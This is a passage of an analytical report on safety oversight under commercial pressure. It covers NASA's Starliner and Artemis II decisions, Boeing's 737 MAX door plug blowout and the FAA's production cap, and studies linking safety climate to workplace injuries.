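The shuttle programme controlled much of the budget of the safety staff who were supposed to challenge its launches. During Columbia's flight, these staff said almost nothing at the meetings about the foam.

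The board recommended a technical authority modelled partly on the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, with its money coming directly from headquarters.

NASA introduced a system of technical authorities in 2005 and revised it a year later. Under the revised system, each programme has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They work beside the programme's staff but report to separate organisations, which pay them from funds outside the programme. The programme manager still decides whether to accept a safety risk, but the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable. The astronauts who will bear the risk must also consent.

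NASA also wrote down what people should do when they disagree with a decision. They can support it despite their doubts or file a formal dissent. A dissent goes to the next level of management, where the programme's side and the technical authorities try to settle it together. If they can't, it moves up another level, and it can go as far as the administrator, who heads the agency.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the redesigned fuel tank. Michael Griffin, then the administrator, overruled them, arguing that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, creating worse schedule pressure later. The two officials did not fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery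 returned safely.

NASA's leaders had heard the objection this time, whereas in 1986 people said they had not. But Griffin was responsible for NASA's schedule and budget as well as its safety, unlike the engineers who decide on the Navy's waivers.

### Buying a ride to the space station

When the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA decided to pay companies to carry its astronauts instead of owning another spacecraft. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing for its Starliner capsule and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for Crew Dragon. NASA wanted two spacecraft so that one would be available if the other was late or grounded, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains. Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020. Starliner fell years behind, and because the price was fixed, Boeing had to pay most of the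 extra cost, which passed $2 billion.

This way of buying also limited what NASA's engineers could learn, so the technical authorities had less information to judge, even though they had their own funding. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes NASA's later investigation as saying that agency teams could not give feedback during key design phases, or insist that Boeing deal with the feedback they had submitted.

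Starliner's thrusters, the small engines that steer it, had problems before the capsule carried a crew. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand, and that some failed on that flight. The capsule never reached the station, because a coding error made it burn too much fuel. Three thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022, according to the magazine Aerospace America. Investigators of these flights often stopped before they found the underlying cause, or accepted a fault as unexplained.

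NASA then agreed to fly a crew without settling the heat problem. The investigators faulted this decision for "mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks". Engineers had come to accept the damage to the shuttle's seals in much the same way.

Boeing also discovered that Starliner did not meet the requirement for its deorbit engines to still work after any two failures. According to SpaceQ (2026), the flaw dated from early in the design, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

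In the five years before that launch, the programme spent 41 of 60 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the dates kept slipping a little at a time. A team that expects to launch within six months has no time for a year-long redesign, even if the launch turns out to be three years away. Long tests never fitted the schedule either, so nobody needed to reject them on grounds of cost. The investigators concluded that being constantly close to launch had restricted the work on reducing risk and worn people out.

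### Five thrusters and an empty capsule

Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams took off in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a flight that NASA expected to last eight to 14 days. As they approached the space station, five thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward and had only weak control over where it pointed. Wilmore flew it by hand while controllers restarted four of the thrusters, and it docked. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said later that if the thrusters had not recovered, the capsule might have been uncontrollable during either docking or a return to Earth.

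Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and in orbit. Steve Stich, who ran NASA's Commercial Crew Program, told reporters a few weeks into the flight that the plan was still to bring the astronauts home on Starliner. Boeing agreed, but other parts of NASA did not. After about two months, the agency still could not estimate how likely the thrusters were to fail again on the way down.

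On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. SpaceX's next capsule launched with two astronauts instead of four to leave seats for Wilmore and Williams, who returned in March 2025. OPB's *Boeing faces hard questions about Starliner and its future in space* (2024) reports that Mark Nappi, the head of Boeing's programme, told staff this was not the decision "we had hoped for".

The empty Starliner landed safely in September. On the way down, a different thruster, on the crew module, failed to fire. That left a single working thruster for one direction of movement, and if it had failed too, anyone on board would have died. Astronauts would probably have survived that landing, so the result does not by itself prove that the managers who wanted to use Starliner were wrong. But the new failure was strong evidence that neither Boeing nor NASA understood the propulsion system well enough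 to promise a safe return.

### What the investigators heard

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025, and the team finished in November. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December, released a redacted report of more than 300 pages on 19 February 2026. For the part on organisation, the team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers.

The three root causes it named were all organisational. NASA's hands-off approach at the start had left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to accept it as a service. Boeing's weak systems engineering had let thrusters run outside their qualified limits. The Commercial Crew Program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful suppliers. NASA acknowledged in its own statement that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission".

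Roulette, reporting for Reuters, writes that NASA officials were afraid Boeing would drop out of the programme, and that this influenced decisions on critical matters. The commercial pressure on NASA by 2024 was therefore the fear of losing a supplier, whereas in 1986 the supplier, Thiokol, had been anxious to keep NASA as its customer.

Crew safety was still the main subject of the meetings, but some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Programme and Boeing managers presented data so optimistically that some listeners took it for lobbying, and one person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some people described yelling, and others told the investigators that colleagues had berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner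 incident a type A mishap* (2026).

The technical authorities were among those who felt that managers undervalued or ignored them, according to a passage in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), a short commentary by a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident. The passage adds that "governance intervention" was necessary before NASA did the extra data analysis that preceded the final decision. Some interviewees also wondered whether several managers were still thinking as they had in the shuttle years, when a crew had no other way home and accepting the risk was often the only choice.

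People gave these recollections after they knew that NASA had judged Starliner too risky, so those who had doubted it may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. Isaacman is not neutral either, since he has flown twice on SpaceX capsules and has long criticised Boeing. But the investigators had finished their work before he took office, and Boeing said that changes it had already made matched the findings.

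### Two instructions that sound alike

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, identified what had divided NASA's staff. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Precourt, a panel member, contrasted two instructions NASA could have given its engineers in June 2024. It could have told them to work towards proving Starliner safe for the return, or to rule Starliner out and plan on another spacecraft until they knew how to make sure the thrusters would not fail again.

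Both place the burden of proof on Starliner's side, at least on paper, but they differ in what happens when a test is unfinished. Under the first, the engineers are looking for a way to say yes, so they keep looking. Under the second, the crew stays on the other spacecraft. Precourt thought the second would have been right, and said many people at NASA had believed they were working under the first.

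NASA had some excuse for the confusion. Managers said all summer that Starliner could evacuate its crew in an emergency, and that may have been sensible even if the capsule was too risky for an ordinary trip home. The alternative in an emergency was to stay on a damaged station, whereas a crew going home on schedule could use a Crew Dragon. People could easily take a public statement that Starliner was "safe" for one purpose as a judgement on the other.

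The panel also criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap, its term for an accident or serious failure. A declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation from the teams involved to the agency's safety office. NASA's highest category, Type A, covers any event costing at least $2 million and, with some exceptions, a spacecraft's unexpected loss of control. Starliner appears to have met the second criterion on the day it approached the station, and the cost eventually came to about $200 million.

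After Starliner's uncrewed flight in 2019, NASA declared a "high visibility close call", a less serious category than a mishap. It declared nothing after the crewed flight in 2024, and in Precourt's view this left unclear for months who owned the risk and who could make the decision. Isaacman blamed the lack of a declaration on concern for the programme's reputation. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) told staff that the Commercial Crew Program had at first investigated itself. He declared a Type A mishap only when he released the report. GM's staff had similarly put off their recall.

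### Did the system work?

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) had earlier praised a process "rooted in a strong safety culture". It reported that NASA had demanded proof that Starliner's return was safe instead of making dissenters prove otherwise, and that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice. The findings from the 66 interviews a year later were nearly the opposite.

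Both accounts may be accurate, because they describe different meetings. Panel members sat in on the flight readiness reviews, where senior officials made the final decision, and by then the burden of proof was where it belonged. The interviews covered the weeks of working meetings before that. The investigators said that matters improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some of its people and senior leaders became more involved. Even in its favourable report, the panel found it unclear how a Boeing-led team and a NASA board divided decisions between them, and how a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew's part of the capsule had been waived, apparently without the data to justify it.

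Considerable evidence supports the favourable reading. In 1986 Thiokol's managers could overrule their engineers in a private half-hour discussion. In 2024 managers who wanted to use Starliner could not overrule the people who doubted it. The technical authorities did not depend on the programme for their jobs, the disagreement went up to people with no stake in Boeing's contract, and the astronauts came home in a capsule that nobody doubted.

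However, NASA had advantages in August 2024 that engineers can't usually count on and that Columbia's engineers lacked. Starliner was docked at a station, so engineers had two months to run tests. A rival capsule, Dragon, could carry the crew, though the panel's members had wondered early on whether NASA would seriously consider it. Starliner had also met the objectives that needed people on board by the time it docked, so an empty return set the programme back less than a cancelled launch would have.

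The decision to launch is harder to defend. By then NASA knew that thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights and that heat could push them past their limits, and it accepted the risk. The astronauts were in most danger on the way up, when they briefly lost control of the spacecraft, and no later decision could undo that. The television station KQ2 reported that Isaacman thought Starliner should not have carried a crew when it did.

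Formal dissent was also poorly suited to what went wrong that summer. The Space Review (2024) reported that in August 2024 there were rumours that engineers had filed dissents, and that officials answered that there was not yet a decision to dissent from. The officials were probably right, but the pressure people described came from two months in which managers leaned one way without deciding anything. An engineer can appeal against a decision, but it's much harder to appeal against an agenda or a colleague's tone. Although NASA had run a formal dissent process for nearly twenty years, one official told the investigators that there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams.

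The arrangement NASA built after Columbia probably protected Wilmore and Williams on the way home, but it did not stop the agency from launching them in a capsule with a known, unexplained fault.

### More control or a better supplier

Isaacman wants NASA to know more about what it buys by moving from "insight" into contractors' work to "oversight" of it, and by turning some contractor jobs back into government ones. No crew will fly on Starliner until NASA understands and corrects the technical causes and the propulsion system is fully qualified. The agency also cut Boeing's contract from six flights to four and made the next one a cargo flight.

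Zimmerman, who writes about the space industry, thinks this is the wrong lesson. SpaceX worked under the same hands-off arrangement, and its capsule has carried more than a dozen crews for NASA without a mission failure. NASA managed its shuttles far more closely and lost two. If the supplier is the problem, he argues, NASA should stop buying from it.

The contract alone cannot explain Starliner's problems. But a customer has to find out that a supplier is unreliable before it puts people on board, and NASA's engineers could not see enough of Starliner's design to do so. An agency that wants two suppliers also finds it difficult to drop one. Isaacman still wants two, for the same reason as his predecessors, so the motive that affected the engineering decisions remains.

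Independent engineers are only effective if there are enough of them. According to SpaceQ, the safety panel warned in its report for 2025 that budget cuts would reduce NASA's workforce to its smallest size since 1960, and that service contracts make it unclear who is accountable for safety. NASA's summary of the report lists technical authority among the agency's challenges. The Navy's technical authority had similar trouble in the 1990s.

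### The Artemis II heat shield

Meanwhile NASA was preparing another flight with a known fault. Its Orion capsule had flown round the Moon without a crew on Artemis I, and when it returned on 11 December 2022, chunks of charred material broke off its heat shield where the designers had expected the surface to wear away evenly. Sensors showed that the cabin temperature would have stayed comfortable for a crew. Artemis II was to carry four people on a similar trip, and a heat shield of the same material was already on its capsule.

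NASA took until October 2024 to settle on a probable cause. Orion had returned by dipping into the atmosphere, rising and dipping again. Gas that formed inside the shield between the two dips could not escape through the outer layer, and the pressure cracked it. In December 2024 NASA announced that it would change the material on later capsules but fly Artemis II with its existing shield, on a different path through the atmosphere. Replacing the shield would have meant a much longer delay.

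An independent review team had examined the analysis. The team's chair also sat on the safety panel, though the panel says the two roles were separate. The panel had not yet reviewed the engineering when NASA announced the decision. A year later, it noted progress on the mission's readiness.

The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent years researching heat shields at NASA. He argued that the agency did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it, and that engineers were again reasoning from a flight that happened to end well. In January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda to a meeting with the engineers and let reporters attend. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with heat shield experience, came to think that NASA understood the problem well enough to fly, but Camarda remained unconvinced.

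NASA handled this objection far better than Ham had handled the requests for photographs. The agency spent nearly two years looking for a cause before it chose a remedy, and its engineers had to explain their decision to an opponent in front of the press. They also had more information than they did for Starliner, because NASA owns much of Orion's design. Still, the meeting took place when the rocket was almost ready to launch and changing the decision would have been most expensive.

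Artemis II flew round the Moon in April 2026 and its crew returned safely. This somewhat supports NASA's analysis, but one safe return can't settle the argument with Camarda, just as the shuttle's early flights did not show that its seals were sound.

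## Boeing's factories, 2024–2026: production speed tied to safety measures

NASA's managers could argue about Starliner's thrusters and Orion's heat shield because they knew that both had had problems. At Boeing, nobody discussed the fault that blew a hole in the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, because the workers who caused it left no record of the job. The FAA then refused to let Boeing increase MAX production until the quality of its work improved.

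### Four missing bolts

The MAX 9 has an opening on each side of the cabin for an extra emergency exit. Airlines that install fewer seats do not need the exit, so Boeing fills the opening with a plug, a panel 29 inches (74 cm) wide and 59 inches (150 cm) high. Air pressure in the cabin pushes the plug outwards against metal stops. A worker can open it only by lifting it clear of the stops, and four bolts keep it from moving upwards.

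Alaska's aircraft had faulty rivets in its fuselage beside the left-hand plug. On 18 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug to reach the rivets, which meant removing its bolts. Somebody closed the plug the next day without putting the bolts back. Boeing delivered the aircraft at the end of October. Over the following weeks of flying, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch, too little to spot in a routine pre-flight check.

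On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, the plug slipped past its stops and blew out at 14,830 feet (4,500 m). The rush of air carried off passengers' belongings, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The pilots turned back and landed safely. According to Good Morning America, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said a single properly fitted bolt could have held the plug in place. The NTSB investigated but never found out who had left the bolts out.

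### The record nobody wrote

Boeing required a removal record whenever workers disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record for the door plug would have listed the steps for restoring it and called for an inspection afterwards. In *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the NTSB found that nobody had created one, so no inspector checked the plug.

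The workers do not seem to have knowingly accepted a risk. Opening a plug was a rare job for specialists, and nobody with experience of it was on duty when the plug was open. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was confusing, and staff had failed to follow it correctly for at least ten years. The FAA had accepted Boeing's attempts to fix this, but they did not work. After the pandemic, Boeing had also hired many people who had never worked on aircraft, and its on-the-job training did little to prepare them for unusual tasks.

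The NTSB blamed poor training, guidance and oversight, and its probable cause statement does not mention the production schedule. But the schedule had shaped how the factory worked. Boeing allowed "traveled work", in which an aircraft could move down the line with jobs unfinished and workers would complete them later, out of sequence. Boeing's finance chief said after the accident that for years the company had "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right".

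When Boeing moved aircraft down the assembly line before establishing that they were complete and correct, it put the commercial goal ahead of the technical one without anyone having to compare the two. Nobody has shown that a worker closed the door plug in a hurry to keep the line moving, so the link between the schedule and the missing bolts is plausible but unproven.

The FAA's inspectors should have noticed the trouble with removal records. The FAA is part of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), whose Office of Inspector General audits it. The office's report *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) counts more than 300 FAA audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, when the rules required 54. However, inspectors often relied on their own experience to choose what to examine, and they seldom visited outside the weekday day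 shift. Their database recorded a manufacturing process only if they found something wrong with it, so the FAA could not tell which of the more than 2,400 steps in the 737's final assembly it had never examined.

After the blowout, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselages. They gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one or two weeks, and alleged 97 breaches by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. The shorter notice may have helped the auditors find the alleged breaches, but so would the size and length of the audit.

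### What 250 interviews and a survey can show

After the two MAX crashes, Congress had ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. The panel started work in March 2023, and its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024, seven weeks after the blowout. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, considered seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

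The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and many employees did not understand their part in them. Boeing had also reorganised the supervision of the employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The change made it harder for managers to punish these employees for unwelcome findings, but managers could still do so through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, the panel also complained that Boeing had produced no quantifiable measures of whether its safety programmes worked.

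The size of the review is weak evidence of how bad Boeing was. Panels that have to make recommendations will find some to make at any company, and this one examined only Boeing, so nobody knows how many findings a well-run rival would have received. Interviews can't establish how common a problem is unless the interviewers pick people at random, but they are better at showing how something works. A few credible accounts can be enough to show that layoff rankings give managers a way to retaliate, even if nobody knows how often managers use it.

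In May 2024 Boeing asked about 2,100 manufacturing staff whether they agreed with a statement that pressure to meet the schedule did not make their own team relax its standards. Only 47 per cent gave a favourable answer. Boeing concluded that "Schedule pressure is still significant" and sent the survey to the FAA with its safety plan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) made the result public.

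Some of the other 53 per cent may have given a neutral answer rather than said that their team cut corners. The statement is also worded in the negative, which people can misread. With 2,100 answers, random variation would move the result by only about two points, but bias could matter more. Staff may have exaggerated the pressure out of anger at management, or played it down for fear that managers would trace their answers. To learn whether standards slipped, Boeing would have to compare the teams' answers with the defects that inspectors later found in their work.

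The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff also argued that if people felt this much pressure when the FAA allowed 38 aircraft a month, it must have been worse in 2018, when Boeing built up to 52. That doesn't follow, because pressure depends partly on how much a workforce can handle. New recruits may struggle more at 38 a month, or fewer, than experienced workers do at 52.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other violations, the agency said, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to sign off a 737 MAX that the colleague had found did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing paid the fine, but the payment was not disclosed, according to *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026).

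### A speed limit with conditions

The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month in January 2024. The next month it told Boeing to write a plan for fixing its quality problems, and Boeing submitted the plan in May. The FAA and Boeing agreed on six measures that the FAA would review when considering any request to raise the production rate.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | The share of current staff with the core skills for their jobs |
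| "Notice of escape" rework hours | Time spent correcting defective work from Spirit and Boeing's own parts factories |
| Supplier shortages | Missing parts per day |
| Rework hours per aircraft | Time spent redoing work in final assembly |
| Travelers at rollout | Jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory |
| Ticketing quality escapes | Defects found around the final checks before the airworthiness certificate |

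The FAA's production cap changed the order of Boeing's decisions, because the company had to meet safety requirements before it could build planes faster. The burden of proof was also on Boeing, so the FAA did not have to show that a faster line would be dangerous. The cap had no end date and would stay until the FAA was satisfied, whereas at Davis-Besse regulators had committed themselves to a deadline they could not justify.

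Tying production speed to safety measures was also a much bigger incentive than a fine. Going from 38 to 47 aircraft a month adds 108 a year. If Boeing earned $10 million on each, which is less than Moody's once estimated, the increase would be worth over $1 billion a year, and the $3.1 million fine would be less than a third of the profit on one aircraft.

Several of the measures deal with what went wrong at Renton. If fuselages arrive with sound rivets, nobody needs to open a door plug to repair them, and if fewer unfinished jobs move down the line with the aircraft, workers do less out of sequence. Boeing also introduced "move ready" criteria, under which staff assess the hazards before an aircraft moves to the next position. These criteria are the closest the factory has come to putting the technical question first. In *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, Boeing reports that it has assessed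 more than 10,000 such moves and has halved the unfinished work on 737s at rollout since March 2024. It did not say how often an assessment stopped the line.

The measures can miss problems because they mostly count recorded ones. Nobody recorded the removal of the plug, so the missing bolts would not have shown up in any of the six figures unless somebody had noticed them. A team can also improve its figures by not recording defects. The best protection against this is an inspector who checks a sample of aircraft independently of Boeing's records.

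Outsiders can't easily judge the results. Hamilton, an aviation analyst, pointed out that Boeing had issued press releases about its progress with little supporting data. When Manufacturing Dive asked in January 2025, Boeing replied that its plan was "on track".

### Boeing's model for a faster line

Boeing also used its own risk model, which Don Ruhmann, its chief aerospace safety officer, described in Hofacker's *Q&A with Don Ruhmann, Boeing's Chief Aerospace Safety Officer*. His team examined how a change in the production rate would affect each process used to build an aircraft, and then each barrier that stops a defect from reaching an airline. Ruhmann called this "the key to getting to rate".

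In a hypothetical factory, a defect has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses one defect in ten, so one defect in 1,000 reaches an airline. If a faster line tires the staff and each check misses 15 in 100, about 3.4 defects in 1,000 get through. If the factory is also building 24 per cent more aircraft, each with as many defects as before, roughly four times as many defects reach airlines every month. A manager looking at one check at a time would miss how much a small loss of care at each one increases the overall risk.

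The door plug shows that the checks may not be independent. The inspection did not happen because one record was missing, so a model that treated the mechanic and the inspector as separate barriers would have underestimated the risk. Ruhmann did not give the model's results. Boeing also wanted the higher rate before it ran the analysis, as the makers of the Nimrod safety case wanted to find the aircraft safe before they did theirs. Here, though, the regulator could refuse the higher rate and had separate figures to look at.

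### A code of ethics and a new bonus formula

The FAA also changed the rules for the whole industry. A safety management system (SMS) is a firm's formal process for finding hazards, assessing and reducing their risk, and checking that the measures work. Boeing first promised an SMS in a 2015 settlement with the FAA over production problems. It announced a voluntary system in 2019, which the FAA accepted in 2020. In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the NTSB concluded that for two years before the accident the system had been inadequate, had lacked formal FAA oversight and had not found risks before they caused harm.

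A rule published in April 2024 requires aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS) in operation by May 2027. Each manufacturer must also have a code of ethics that applies to everyone from factory staff to top executives and makes clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority.

Read literally, the code demands strict priority, but under the rest of the system a firm has to reduce each risk to an acceptable level, and it has a large say in what counts as acceptable. The code therefore makes more sense as a rule about order, like the IAEA's "overriding priority". But a written priority proves little by itself, since Dennis Muilenburg gave Congress much the same assurance about Boeing, which had built the MAX.

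In March 2024 Boeing also announced that safety and quality would account for 60 per cent of the annual bonus score in its airliner division, for executives as well as other staff. Financial results had previously counted for 75 per cent, and safety and quality had shared the rest with other operational goals. Boeing says it now includes safety and quality measures in the performance reviews of executives and employees.

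Pay no longer depends on output alone, which the IAEA's advisers listed as a warning sign in 1991. But a manager whose bonus falls when defects rise has a reason to discourage people from reporting them, so the bonus formula is safer if it rewards finding problems and fixing them quickly. Financial results still make up a large share of the formula, and faster production improves them.

### Boeing gets its authority back

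The FAA raised its cap on 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Boeing had trouble reaching the new rate, and Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported in September that wing production was lagging. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was cautious in June about going to 52, but by October he was aiming for that rate in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

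In July 2026 the FAA also gave back Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Each certificate confirms that a particular finished aircraft is fit to fly, and is separate from approval of the design, which was at issue in the MCAS case. The FAA had taken over issuing the certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's issued them in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the two groups were making similar findings.

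The accident makes the decision look less risky. The FAA was certifying every MAX in October 2023, so its own staff must have passed the Alaska Airlines aircraft with four bolts missing. An inspection of a finished aircraft will rarely reveal a part hidden behind a cabin wall. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said inspectors would now have more time to find defects earlier in manufacturing. Someone could have seen the open plug at that stage.

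The weekly comparison has limits, however, because Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was checking their findings against its own and had a strong reason to be careful about which aircraft they approved in those months. The two groups could also agree and both be wrong if they relied on the same records. In 2024, the inspector general had complained that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when to return this authority.

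In November 2026 the inspector general announced another audit of the FAA, covering its supervision of Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The German article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* reports that the audit will examine the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk at manufacturers. The same month an engineers' union said Boeing would not rule out cutting more than the planned 5 per cent of jobs, according to Australian Aviation's *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe* (2026). The effect on safety will depend on who leaves, because the NTSB had criticised Boeing for managing the last loss of experienced workers badly.

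### Changed culture or close supervision

In June 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's airliner division and use the findings to improve the company's SMS. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had met. The FAA could point to the panel it had in 2024. It accepted all 53 of that panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), and has been tracking Boeing's progress on them. But it is easier to check that a company has carried out a recommendation than to find out whether its mechanics now feel able to stop the line.

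Most of the evidence for real change comes from Boeing itself. Unfinished work at rollout has halved. New employees take a course, and Ruhmann said several of them promised during it to speak up when they drilled a hole wrongly. Ruhmann credited Ortberg with the improvement in culture but admitted that it was "hard to measure until you get out and actually feel it". The 2024 panel had criticised Boeing for the same lack of measurement.

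All of this happened while the FAA could refuse to let Boeing build more aircraft. A company that had truly changed would have behaved much like one that only wanted a higher production limit, so the six measures cannot show which of these Boeing was. Their record from January 2024 to July 2026 does show that Boeing, which often failed to meet standards before the accident, can meet one when over a billion dollars a year depends on it.

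The difference may also fade with time. The 2024 panel based its review on the work of the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that a safety culture "emerges gradually" from practical measures applied persistently. On this view, workers who fill in removal records because the FAA is watching may go on doing it out of habit. Reason also warned that commitments to safety made after a bad accident are often short-lived. Boeing's record fits this warning better than the hope that good habits will last, because it promised an SMS in 2015 and again after the MAX crashes, and the door plug still left the factory without its bolts.

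Reliable supervision would protect passengers about as well as a changed culture, but the FAA had failed for ten years to get Boeing's removal records in order, and its inspectors see only a small part of the factory work. The safety of the rest depends on what workers do when an aircraft is late and no inspector is there.

The aircraft that the FAA and Boeing certified in alternate weeks could provide some evidence. Airlines report the defects they find after delivery, so the FAA could check whether more got through in Boeing's weeks, and whether the number rises now that Boeing certifies alone. Boeing could also repeat the May 2024 survey question and publish the answers, to show whether the 47 per cent has risen or fallen as production has sped up.

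## Studies across many firms: safety priorities, financial pressure and accidents

Boeing has not published evidence on whether the factory teams that felt the most schedule pressure also made the most mistakes. Researchers have made similar comparisons across thousands of workplaces, usually by counting worker injuries.

Accident reports cannot show whether production pressure makes accidents more likely. An investigator who arrives after a disaster nearly always finds a tight schedule or a budget cut, but most firms have those. If production pressure were present at nine in ten firms that had an accident and at nine in ten that did not, it would not explain why only some firms had accidents. Investigators rarely learn the second figure, because they seldom interview employees at firms where nothing has gone wrong.

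Investigators also know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of past events and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it more likely than others did, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An engineer's warning likewise looks more decisive after a crash than it did among the other memos of that month.

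### Asking workers what comes first

The safety climate questionnaire that Zohar and Luria published in 2005 has 16 statements about a worker's direct supervisor. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) gives examples such as "Insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable". Workers mark each statement from 1 to 5, and researchers average the marks for the team. Such statements cover everyday precautions, so they show whether a supervisor enforces known rules.

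*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combines many earlier studies of safety climate and injuries into one estimate, a method called meta-analysis. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) then separates injuries before each survey from injuries after it. The table gives both papers' correlations, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that a better climate always goes with fewer injuries.

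| Comparison | Correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Group climate and injuries (Christian and colleagues) | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |
| One person's view of the climate and injuries (Christian and colleagues) | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
| Past injuries and group climate (Beus and colleagues) | −0.29 | 10 samples, 251 groups |
| Group climate and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.24 | 11 samples, 448 groups |

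Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. In the first meta-analysis, group climate therefore accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in injuries, and an individual's own view for about 2 per cent. The link with group climate was stronger when the injuries came from medical or government records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own (−0.21), although only two samples used self-reports. This suggests that the link does not arise just because disgruntled workers give low marks for safety climate and also remember more injuries.

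Christian and colleagues also examined work pressure, the closest measure in these studies to production pressure. Among individuals, it had almost no correlation with injuries (0.07, from more than 21,000 people). Among groups, the correlation was 0.33, but from only three studies and 103 groups. These surveys are therefore weak evidence that pressure hurts people, and somewhat better evidence that giving priority to safety protects them.

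Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, combined 203 samples totaling more than 186,000 people. They found that in every industry they examined, a supportive environment explained more of the differences in safety than any other factor. The most important job demand, such as physical hazards or complex work, varied by industry.

### Which comes first, climate or injuries?

Most of the studies in the first meta-analysis measured safety climate and injuries at the same time. Many researchers surveyed workers, counted the previous year's injuries and treated those injuries as an effect of climate. Beus and colleagues pointed out that this gets the timing backwards, since workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may well conclude that their managers do not care about safety.

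They found that past injuries predict climate (a correlation of −0.29) at least as well as climate predicts later injuries (−0.24). The difference is too small to rank the two effects, given how few groups were involved. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found the opposite ranking, but it mixed data on individuals with data on groups. The most useful questions were those about managers' commitment to safety, which had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. Predictions got weaker as researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to a workplace today.

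A third factor could also cause both a poor climate and injuries. Of the questionnaires that departed from the standard definition of climate, half asked how dangerous the job was. A roofer with an excellent supervisor may rate the job as more dangerous than an office worker with a careless one would, and is also more likely to fall. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a more recent study, found a strong link between climate and safe behaviour among hospital staff but called for research to establish causation.

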